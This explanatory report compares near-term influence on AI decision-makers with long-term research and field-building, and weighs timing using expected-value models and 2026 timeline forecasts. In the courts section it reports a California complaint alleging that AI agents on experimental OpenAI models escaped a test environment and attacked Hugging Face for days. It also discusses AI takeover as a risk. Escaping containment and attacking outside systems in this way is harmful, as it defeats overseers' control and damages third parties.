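# Influencing AI decision-makers in the next few years, compared with long-term research and field-building

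## Who makes decisions about AI, and what a short time horizon means

Efforts to influence how advanced AI develops fall roughly into two groups. Some people try to change what governments or AI companies will decide in the next few years by briefing legislators, drafting bills, filing lawsuits, funding candidates or arguing their case inside the companies. Others study problems, train people and earn a reputation for expertise to influence decisions that may come much later and that nobody can yet describe in detail. The mix that funders and people choosing a career settle on depends partly on how soon they expect very capable AI to arrive.

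Short-horizon influence is work intended to change a particular decision within roughly the next five years. In June 2026, for example, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft bill that would preempt, or override, state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An advocate who asks Trahan to remove the preemption clause before a vote and a company lobbyist who asks her to keep it are both doing short-horizon influence.

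Long-horizon research aims to inform decisions that are more than about five years away, or that nobody can yet specify. A historian might work out how inspectors checked compliance with nuclear arms treaties, in case governments someday want to check compliance with an AI treaty.

Field-building means increasing the number, skill, connections and standing of the people who work on a subject. A fellowship that places machine-learning engineers in government offices for a year is field-building, whatever the engineers do there. It can also influence decision-makers in the short term, since one of the engineers might be drafting a bill by the second month.

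### The decision-makers and their powers

A decision-maker here is a person or body with the authority to change how advanced AI is built, released or governed. In *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research field, Maas (2023) uses the term "key actors" and distinguishes those who shape AI directly from those who matter because they can change the first group's decisions.

Legislatures have the widest powers. They can require licences, ban a practice, or amend older law on liability, copyright or government purchasing so that it covers AI. The US Congress can also preempt state laws, as the Trahan and Obernolte draft would. But a bill needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects this requirement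 to limit what the Congress elected in November 2026 can pass. The Democrats don't have enough seats to override a veto alone. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), counted 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for them, while an override takes 290 and 67 if everyone votes. They would fall short even if they won all ten House seats missing from the count.

Congress can investigate without the president's consent, though. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to question federal agencies and the companies on matters such as how developers test models before release. Investigations don't change the law, but they force people to explain their decisions.

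Executive agencies hold powers that legislatures have delegated to them. They write and enforce rules, settle some disputes and publish non-binding guidance that companies often follow. In the United States, the Commerce Department decides which advanced AI chips can be exported. Its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly the AI Safety Institute, evaluates models and works on standards. The Department of War buys from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and sets limits on military use. The president can issue executive orders, restrict foreign investment and direct research funding.

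State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have become unusually active. They can sue under general consumer law without waiting for an AI statute. On October 14, 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits rest on state laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, reads the suits as a sign that attorneys general are now willing to move quickly against AI developers. A month later, the California Attorney General's Office announced its own suit against OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

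Courts decide those cases, and the remedies can go well beyond money. The California office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. The state wants penalties and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge who granted the injunction could change how a frontier developer tests its models without any new legislation. Courts can also strike down actions by an agency or a president, and their rulings guide later cases, but they can act only after someone sues.

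Inside a company, executives decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. The board appoints and removes the chief executive, and Maas lists authority to pause research among the powers a board can hold. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room than those of an ordinary company to weigh a social mission against shareholders' returns. It can take some work to find out who makes a given decision. The California complaint, for example, names both OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants.

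Staff rarely have formal authority over a release, but the company cannot build models without them. They can refuse work, walk out, or report concerns to the authorities. An internal memo can also have some force, because a documented warning makes the company easier to hold liable if it goes ahead anyway. Investors can vote their shares, push to replace a chief executive, or decline to invest more.

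The American decision-makers have counterparts elsewhere, such as the European Commission, the European Parliament and China's State Council. Maas also includes less obvious bodies, such as the European organisations that write technical standards for the EU's AI Act and the few firms that supply chipmaking equipment.

These decision-makers also lobby one another. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). An advocate who cannot get a meeting with a senator may have more success with the attorney general of the senator's state.

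### When the harm falls and when the decision falls

AI ethics research uses "near-term" and "long-term" differently from this report. There, near-term issues are usually the problems of existing systems, such as biased algorithms, lost privacy and self-driving car accidents, and long-term issues are usually the dangers of much more advanced AI. These categories describe kinds of harm and don't specify when anyone has to make decisions about them.

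Even as a way of sorting harms it works badly. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions from the literature and found four different dimensions tangled together:

- capabilities: whether the work concerns current AI systems or far more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether it looks at immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future;
- certainty: whether the issue is well understood or speculative;
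- extremity: whether it covers harms of every size or gives priority to the very large ones.

Each of the four is a spectrum, and a project can fall at a different point on each one. Today's systems can have very long-lasting effects, for instance by changing how much privacy people expect or by entrenching inequality. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect questions about such effects because they belong to neither the near-term nor the long-term camp.

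They also give an example of two sides talking past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. The two sides actually disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to make progress.

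Some people still infer, as Etzioni did, that a danger is not urgent because it is far off. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 analysis of opinions about AI risk, found two speakers making this inference. It is sound only if the decisions that shape the danger are also far off, and often they are not. A campaign about a catastrophe that may be twenty years away can try to influence a vote next month, because the vote will determine what information regulators collect in the meantime. Conversely, addressing a harm that people suffer today may depend on a decision ten years away. The date of the decision is therefore separate from Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions.

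| | Decision within about five years | Decision later, or not yet specifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Harm happening now | An attorney general sues over how a chatbot treats children | A scholar studies changing privacy norms for a future rewrite of privacy law |
| Harm expected later | A campaign asks a legislator to vote for catastrophic-risk reporting | A historian studies treaty inspection for a possible AI treaty |

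The priority-setting scheme in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) comes closer to including the date of the decision. It rates risks by their potential consequences and by urgency, which depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it is spreading and how long intervention will remain possible. A risk that has not yet hurt anyone can therefore be rated more urgent because there is little time to intervene. The rating still combines present harm and the time left to act in one score, so an advocate would want to separate them before planning.

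People keep confusing the two timings, partly because present harms are easier to see. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), an analysis of AI policy in Africa, separates "proximate" risks from existing systems from "structural" risks that may grow as AI becomes more capable. It observes that proximate risks get more political attention, partly because deepfakes affect politicians themselves. Decision-makers may well consider requests about present harms sooner as a result. The analysis also treats the two kinds of safety as complementary, since handling proximate risks poorly can make structural ones worse.

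People also associate extreme harm with the distant future less than they used to. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered estimates from 272 experts of the chance that various AI risks would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. For harm from people acting on false beliefs, the estimate was 12.8% (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%). These estimates are judgments and could be badly wrong, but a large group of experts considered catastrophe possible within five years, a risk that would once have been called "long-term".

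### From studying a problem to carrying out a policy

Maas divides research on governing advanced AI into three lines of work, which roughly follow one another. Problem-clarifying work studies how the technology may develop, who is likely to build it, and what laws and attitudes already surround it. Option-identifying work maps the decision-makers, the powers each holds, and how outsiders can reach them. Prescriptive work sets priorities and proposes particular policies. It ends in what Maas calls a policy product, a proposal specific enough to present to a decision-maker. Advocates then promote the proposal, and if they succeed, officials or company staff have to carry it out.

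In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorted AI risks by the strength of the evidence for them. It listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks with unclear but growing evidence, so it considered policies that would produce more evidence. California then enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and submit summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). The law also gives whistleblowers a right to sue and allows the attorney general to seek penalties of up to $1 million.

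After the bill became law, the work moved to people who had written neither the report nor the bill. According to the bill's official digest, hosted by the news organisation CalMatters, the Office of Emergency Services must create a confidential way for companies to submit their summaries. Those summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A law meant to produce evidence can therefore produce it mainly for officials, and whether they use it well depends on staffing and skill, which no statute guarantees.

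The stages seldom happen strictly in order. A drafter who learns that no committee chair will take up a licensing scheme has to go back and look for another option. When Maas wrote the review, there was more organised work on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete proposals, so an advocate with a sympathetic legislator might have had few proposals ready to give them.

### Outputs, effects and counterfactual impact

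An output is something an organisation produces, such as a briefing, report or letter, while an effect is a change in what a decision-maker does. Outputs are easy to count because the organisation controls them. But forty briefings may have no effect if the legislators already agreed, or if none of them sat on the relevant committee.

A favorable decision alone is little evidence that a campaign made a difference. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the effort. Suppose a campaign raised a bill's chance of passing from 60% to 65%. Its expected impact is then a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of that bill passing. If the bill would have passed anyway but a year later, the impact is one extra year of the law being in force. Impact can also be negative, when a clumsy campaign provokes opponents who would otherwise have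 stayed inactive.

The letter from the 26 attorneys general shows how hard this is to judge. Eight days before it went out on September 24, 2026, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported for NPR that lawmakers were already expressing a broader willingness to regulate AI, though the path might not be quick. If Congress does pass a law, the letter may have helped, or Congress might have passed the law anyway, and the order of events is not enough to tell which. The same caution applies to California, where a report preceded a law.

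The credit that each contributor can claim also may not add up to the total impact. If a bill needed both a law professor's draft and a union's endorsement, it would have failed if either had been missing, so the professor and the union can each claim the whole result. If either contribution would have been enough, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the bill passed because of them. Funders who add up the claims of the groups they support will overcount in the first case and undercount in the second.

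Evaluators of short-term influence can at least examine the decision afterwards, and sometimes a legislator will say what changed their mind. Long-term research and field-building go years without a decision to examine. In the meantime, evaluators mostly rely on outputs, such as papers published and fellows placed, and judge where those are likely to lead.

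## How the expected arrival of advanced AI changes which work is worth doing

Suppose a researcher can spend the next year either briefing congressional staff on a bill or training graduate students who will become experts around 2034. If AI systems take over AI research in 2027, the students will probably be too late to affect the most important decisions. If that happens in 2040, the students may matter far more than the bill. The researcher has to choose without knowing when it will happen.

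The usual method is to calculate expected value. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some stated level, usually given as probabilities over years. Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be the true one. The value V of a strategy s is the sum, over every timeline t, of the timeline's probability p and the strategy's leverage L on it, multiplied together:

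V(s) = Σ p(t) × L(s, t)

Two people who agree on how likely advanced AI is to arrive by any given date can still be right to choose different work, because leverage depends on a person's skills, job and money. In *What timelines to act on*, an essay collecting arguments for early and late timelines, Delaney observes that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to the leverage.

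### When an hour of work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered when work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, does the most good. His main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness, was that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what would help. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that a different kind mattered, or that companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

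Other kinds of work are better done early. Working out which problems to tackle (Ord's "course setting") prevents more wasted effort the sooner it happens. People who train earlier have more years to use what they learned. A movement's growth compounds, and Ord suggested that an hour of early movement-building could produce a hundred hours of labour later. Some research also has serial depth, meaning one stage has to finish before the next can start. Ord advised building general resources first, such as money, political influence and committed people, and leaving most of the specialised work until the problem was closer.

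This advice assumed that advanced AI was decades away. Ord cited a survey in which the median date experts gave for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a group of leading researchers. At 20% annual growth, an hour of work becomes nearly a hundred hours in 25 years, but only two and a half in five years. A shorter timeline therefore removes most of the benefit of growth. It also weakens the reason for waiting, because the problem is now close enough to understand better.

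*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) accounts for uncertainty about when a risk will arrive. If it arrives early, only the people already working on it can do anything about it, while many more will be able to help if it arrives late. Extra work usually helps less once people have done a lot of it, so each hour should count for more when spent on the possibility that the risk arrives early.

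Cotton-Barratt turned this into a model comparing AI that arrives "soon" (S), within 20 years, with AI that arrives "later" (L), 20 to 70 years away. The model assumes that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each doubling adds the same amount. The value of soon work relative to later work is then:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

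Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total resources people will devote to the problem before they need a solution. By the medians of colleagues' estimates, AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later, work on the early scenario was 1.5 times as relevant, and the later scenario would receive 10 times the resources. That gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less likely.

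A second model assumed that work done today attracts more work, which in turn attracts more. In this model, the arrival date doesn't affect the comparison, but the amount of work each problem has already received does. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the sooner one. This makes work on the sooner problem 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on the later one, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable.

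Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude. The inputs were so uncertain that multiplying the estimates for the first model gives anything from 0.12 to 153. Still, the paper weakly supported more work on early arrival, at a time when almost everyone considered it unlikely. Its "soon" period ended in 2035, a date that forecasters in 2026 often consider medium-term.

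### Forethought's three arrival dates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares three dates for the full automation of AI R&D, when AI systems do all the research and engineering that produces better AI.

- By the end of 2027, one of today's leading US companies would very likely get there first. Governments would have made few preparations, and safety funders would not have had time to spend most of their money.
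- By the end of 2035, the United States would probably still lead, but China might. Institutions would have had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level.
- By the end of 2045, the two countries would be about equally likely to lead. The safety field would have had 20 more years to learn and grow, and progress after automation would probably be slower.

The note then separates two ways of improving the long-term future. Let P be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, and let V be the value of the future if there is no takeover. Takeover impact comes from raising P and equals the increase in P multiplied by V. Trajectory impact comes from raising V, for instance by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup, and equals the increase in V multiplied by P. Each kind of work therefore achieves less when the other quantity is low. For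 example, preventing a takeover achieves less if the future will go badly for some other reason.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them to compare V across the three dates. Each probability is conditional on no AI takeover and on the outcomes in the rows above having gone well. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell.

| Chance of: | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
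| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough influence for people with good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people reflecting well and striking good bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

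The future is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's numbers and 54% more on MacAskill's, which the note rounds to 30-50%. The two disagree almost fivefold about how good the 2027 future is, but this hardly affects the choice between dates, which depends only on the ratio. (Taylor's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. The year 2035 still comes out ahead.)

The short timeline loses value mainly because very rapid progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The authors rate the 2045 timeline lower mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then. A reader who rejects that political judgment would rate 2045 higher.

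Someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore focus on a 2027 timeline only if they could reduce the risk by 30-50% more on that timeline than on a 2035 one. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition, since a short timeline leaves no time to train anyone else. For funders, spending tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two is very hard, while a slower timeline gives organisations time to grow. It might also give funders a long period in which to pay for safety research done by AI systems, which is easier to expand than research done by human staff. Forethought therefore suggests that funders focus on 2035. It suggests that people doing trajectory work focus on timelines of ten years or more, because the chance of avoiding takeover is higher on those timelines.

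A funder can plan for one year and spend in another. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably spend more now, and a grant made now to start a research group could produce results in 2035.

Taylor and MacAskill call the note rough. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have made the future under a short timeline look most valuable. They care more about the conceptual point that people should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

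### A worked example

The Forethought note deliberately leaves out how likely each timeline is. The following example puts that back in. All of its numbers are invented.

| | Short timeline | Medium timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 40% |
| Reduction in takeover risk (percentage points) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Value of the future without takeover | 1 | 1.4 |
| Leverage (reduction × value) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
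| Expected value (probability × leverage) | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The remaining 40% covers later arrival or none, where neither effort is assumed to help. Preparing for the short timeline has slightly more leverage, but after weighting by probability, preparing for the medium timeline is almost twice as valuable.

How wrong would the assumptions have to be to reverse this? Changing one at a time, the short timeline would win if:

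- its probability rose above 37%, with the medium timeline still at 40%;
- the effort reduced risk on the short timeline by more than 2.8 points;
- the value of the future on the medium timeline fell below 0.75, which is worse than on the short one.

Forethought's detailed estimates of how much each future is worth matter less here than the probabilities. If both futures were worth 1, the medium timeline would still score higher, at 0.40 to 0.30.

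The table also counts each effort's effect only on the timeline it was designed for, while the formula adds up its effects on all timelines. Suppose the short-timeline work also reduces risk by 0.5 points if the medium timeline is the true one. That adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.28 and brings its total to 0.58. It now comes out slightly ahead, provided the medium-timeline work has no effect on the short timeline. A commenter replying to Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) thinks that short-timeline work commonly helps on longer timelines too, and that work aimed at long timelines tends to carry over less well in practice. Short-timeline work can also do harm on longer timelines, since an urgent campaign may use up people and credibility that later work needs.

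Not everyone has to choose the same timeline. If the two problems are equally hard, returns follow Cotton-Barratt's logarithm and the total budget is fixed, it is best to divide the budget in proportion to each timeline's probability times the value of the future in that timeline. In the example, these products are 0.20 for the short timeline and 0.56 for the medium one, so they would get about 26% and 74% of the budget.

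### Arguments for aiming early or late

Delaney's list includes neglectedness, which is Cotton-Barratt's argument that if AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each of them counts for more. Whether this holds depends on where people are already working. Ord thinks that governments and academics do too little about early arrival, while professionals in AI safety may already do too much. Another reply to his essay disagrees, saying that researchers studying problems other than alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) almost never ask how to solve them on a short timeline. Delaney suggests measuring how the safety community divides its effort. Until then, the neglectedness argument favors advising a parliament that has never considered early arrival over joining a large safety team.

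Predictability also favours work aimed at short timelines. An advocate in 2026 knows which companies, officials and kinds of AI would be involved if advanced AI came in 2028, but can't know this for 2040. This is a good reason to do detailed work on the near future, but only a weak reason against saving money or learning statistics, which will be useful in most versions of 2040. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues didn't think the advantage was enormous. Their median estimate was 1.5, and one of the five thought it ran the other way.

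Option value is another reason to favor short-timeline work. If progress turns out to be slow, people can shift their money and most of their skills to long-timeline work, but people who prepared for 2045 can't get the years back if AI arrives in 2028. Reputation is harder to transfer. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI improving itself very rapidly, was meant as an illustration, but many people took it as a prediction. Ord expects some of them to dismiss its authors, and perhaps the wider community, if 2027 passes without incident.

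Much of the field is young and will have more influence later, which gives many people a reason to focus on longer timelines. Delaney thinks staff at frontier developers and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each timeline is.

Delaney also suggests that anyone who considers the Trump administration unusually unlikely to regulate AI might prefer to plan for longer timelines. The administration's term ends in January 2029, so this argument supports planning for 2030 over 2027 but is barely relevant to whether to plan for 2045.

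Two more of the arguments depend on how likely a catastrophe is overall. Someone who thinks it unlikely may believe that most of the danger lies in unusually short timelines, and should concentrate on those. But people who think it very likely should focus on long timelines if they believe that humanity survives only if AI comes late, as they may. The two arguments can't both apply to the same person, so together they give the field no clear direction.

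Delaney finds the reasons for short timelines a bit stronger and tentatively suggests acting on the 30th-percentile timeline, the date by which one thinks advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving. For Ord, who gives a one-in-five chance by about 2031 and an even chance by 2038, that date would fall between those years. Delaney admits that choosing a single date is very simplistic.

### Work that cannot be hurried

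For some tasks, it makes sense to do short-timeline work now and leave the rest for later, if there is still time. A six-month study of treaty inspection, for example, could start in 2030, when its author would know more about the AI systems that inspectors would have to check.

The rule fails for work with a minimum duration. Suppose an adviser needs five years of doctoral research and four years in a ministry before ministers trust their judgment. An adviser who starts in 2026 is ready in 2035. If a funder waits until 2030 to see whether AI progress is slow, the adviser is ready in 2039. Doubling the grant in 2030 could train twice as many people, but none would be ready by 2035.

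Compounding growth causes a similar problem. If a network grows by 20% a year, starting it five years late leaves it at 40% of the size it would otherwise have been, for as long as that growth continues. Delaney therefore makes an exception to the option-value argument for community-building, which nobody can rush at the end.

Ord gives some examples from experience. Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, in 2009, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord picked these successes in hindsight, and the examples leave out fields that never took off.

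It's also unclear how much lead time research needs. In a 2014 essay, Ord was least certain about serial depth, the extent to which each stage of work must wait for the one before it. The business examples he found suggested a couple of years at most. A funder should probably ask applicants which stages of a project must be done in order, and how long each takes.

Slow work can keep much of its expected value when the arrival date of advanced AI is uncertain. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to real influence. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives by then and makes the book useless, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. The commenter who favours short timelines gives a 50% chance of full AI R&D automation within five years. If that automation would make the book useless, the book keeps only half its expected value. It is still the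 better choice if it would otherwise have been three times as valuable as its author's next-best project.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord argues in a 2026 essay that most people should have broad timelines for transformative AI, rather than short or long ones. Ord defines transformative AI roughly as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's median date for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

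Part of the argument is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone confident in a narrow range of years has to assume that they see the matter more clearly than many equally capable experts. Individual experts also tend to give wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is known for short timelines, but in the forecast that Ord cites, his 80% interval for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. His most likely year was 2028, and his median was 2030.

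Ord converts that forecast into US presidential terms: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but an advocate who planned only for it would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong term.

Ord warns officials against using uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive to justify picking whichever credible date suits them, or waiting for clear evidence, which may not come before the AI does. He recommends giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it, while keeping some projects that take five years or more. These longer projects should depend less on which companies and politicians are powerful today. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded that July, he still argued for considering a wide range of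 arrival dates and thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

### How far current forecasts spread

Four months later, the AI evaluation group METR published evidence that progress at Anthropic had sped up a lot. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index were rising 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded overall that progress was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

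Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that training compute was not growing fast enough to explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may differ.

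Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and thought that those models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

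Predicting when advanced AI will arrive from a doubled rate of progress takes further assumptions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much faster researchers must be working. If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so in a simple model their labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that METR's report moved many people towards shorter timelines, but that the estimates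 could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later forecasts. In April and May 2026, the institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

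Those dates assume that it happens before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, so the date with an even chance is later than 2050. The survey also came before METR's assessment, and at least one of the survey's shorter-term forecasts was soon in doubt. Experts expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. By May 8, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

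The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts an earlier milestone in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of the three forecasters gives it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The group estimates actual progress has run at about 70-90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. All its forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down.

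| Source | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Rate of improvement at Anthropic on well-specified tasks | About 2 times the earlier rate |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, cited by Ord | AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel agreement that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

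The forecasts in the table are for different milestones, so averaging their dates would make no sense. AI could automate most coding years before it outperforms professionals in every office job, and a person could therefore accept both the earliest and the latest forecasts. The useful milestone is the one after which a particular piece of work would come too late. That is the automation of AI research itself for someone pressing for rules on automated AI R&D, while the institute's AGI definition is a closer fit for someone designing pensions for a world with little office work.

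Someone in the first position might respond to METR's findings by raising the probability of the short timeline in the invented example from 20% to 40% and lowering that of the medium timeline from 40% to 30%. The short-timeline work would then have the higher expected value, at 0.60 compared with 0.42. The pension designer could reasonably make no changes after reading the same assessment.

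## Turning a broad aim into a specific request

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that, within hours of one another on November 30, 2026, the leaders of three frontier developers called for limits on AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to develop the next one. A legislative drafter could start on Amodei's proposal immediately, but Hassabis's principle would need much more work first, because people who agree with it could still disagree about what it forbids.

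### Intermediate goals

An advocate who wants to reduce the risk from AI first has to choose a narrower goal. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, published in March 2023, defines an intermediate goal as one that is more directly actionable than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less so than a particular intervention. One of its examples, from global health, is developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. In AI, an intermediate goal might be the ability to slow automated AI R&D. An advocate could pursue that goal by requesting a waiting period, a cap on the computing power companies spend on research, or a regulator's power to stop a training run.

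A badly chosen goal can do harm. For example, slowing the most careful company might let a less careful one take the lead. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that people in the field knew of few intermediate goals that were clearly worth pursuing. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced colleagues and found very little agreement on which would do more good than harm. They didn't even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer.

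Muehlhauser named two other bottlenecks. Very few people shared his concern with the long-term future (he guessed a few thousand worldwide), and it was hard to define useful research projects for people who didn't share it. Clearer goals would have eased both problems, since Open Philanthropy could then have paid anyone competent to pursue them. In the meantime, he advised many people to build skills and credibility for a later "crunch time" when the most important decisions would be made. He thought this period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 if it came before 2100.

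A commenter who had helped governments plan for the long term disagreed that the work was so hard, and thought almost nobody had tried it. Several research organisations had told the commenter that working out policy goals was someone else's job. The commenter proposed the goal that people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions when needed, and derived policies from it, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI. Muehlhauser replied that people had done more of this work in private than the commenter knew, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already agree. He added that even the commenter's goal lacked consensus, and that in some cases people objected more because they thought it wouldn't matter much than because they thought it would do harm.

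In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed the field. It contacted 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable and received 107 replies. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals, and what overall plan they would propose for getting through the development of advanced AI safely. It shared the results only with people who requested access and whom it expected to follow a policy on sharing them further, so the public announcement doesn't show which goals respondents favored or how far they disagreed. One critic thought a survey was the wrong method and that someone should instead reason carefully backwards from the outcome they wanted.

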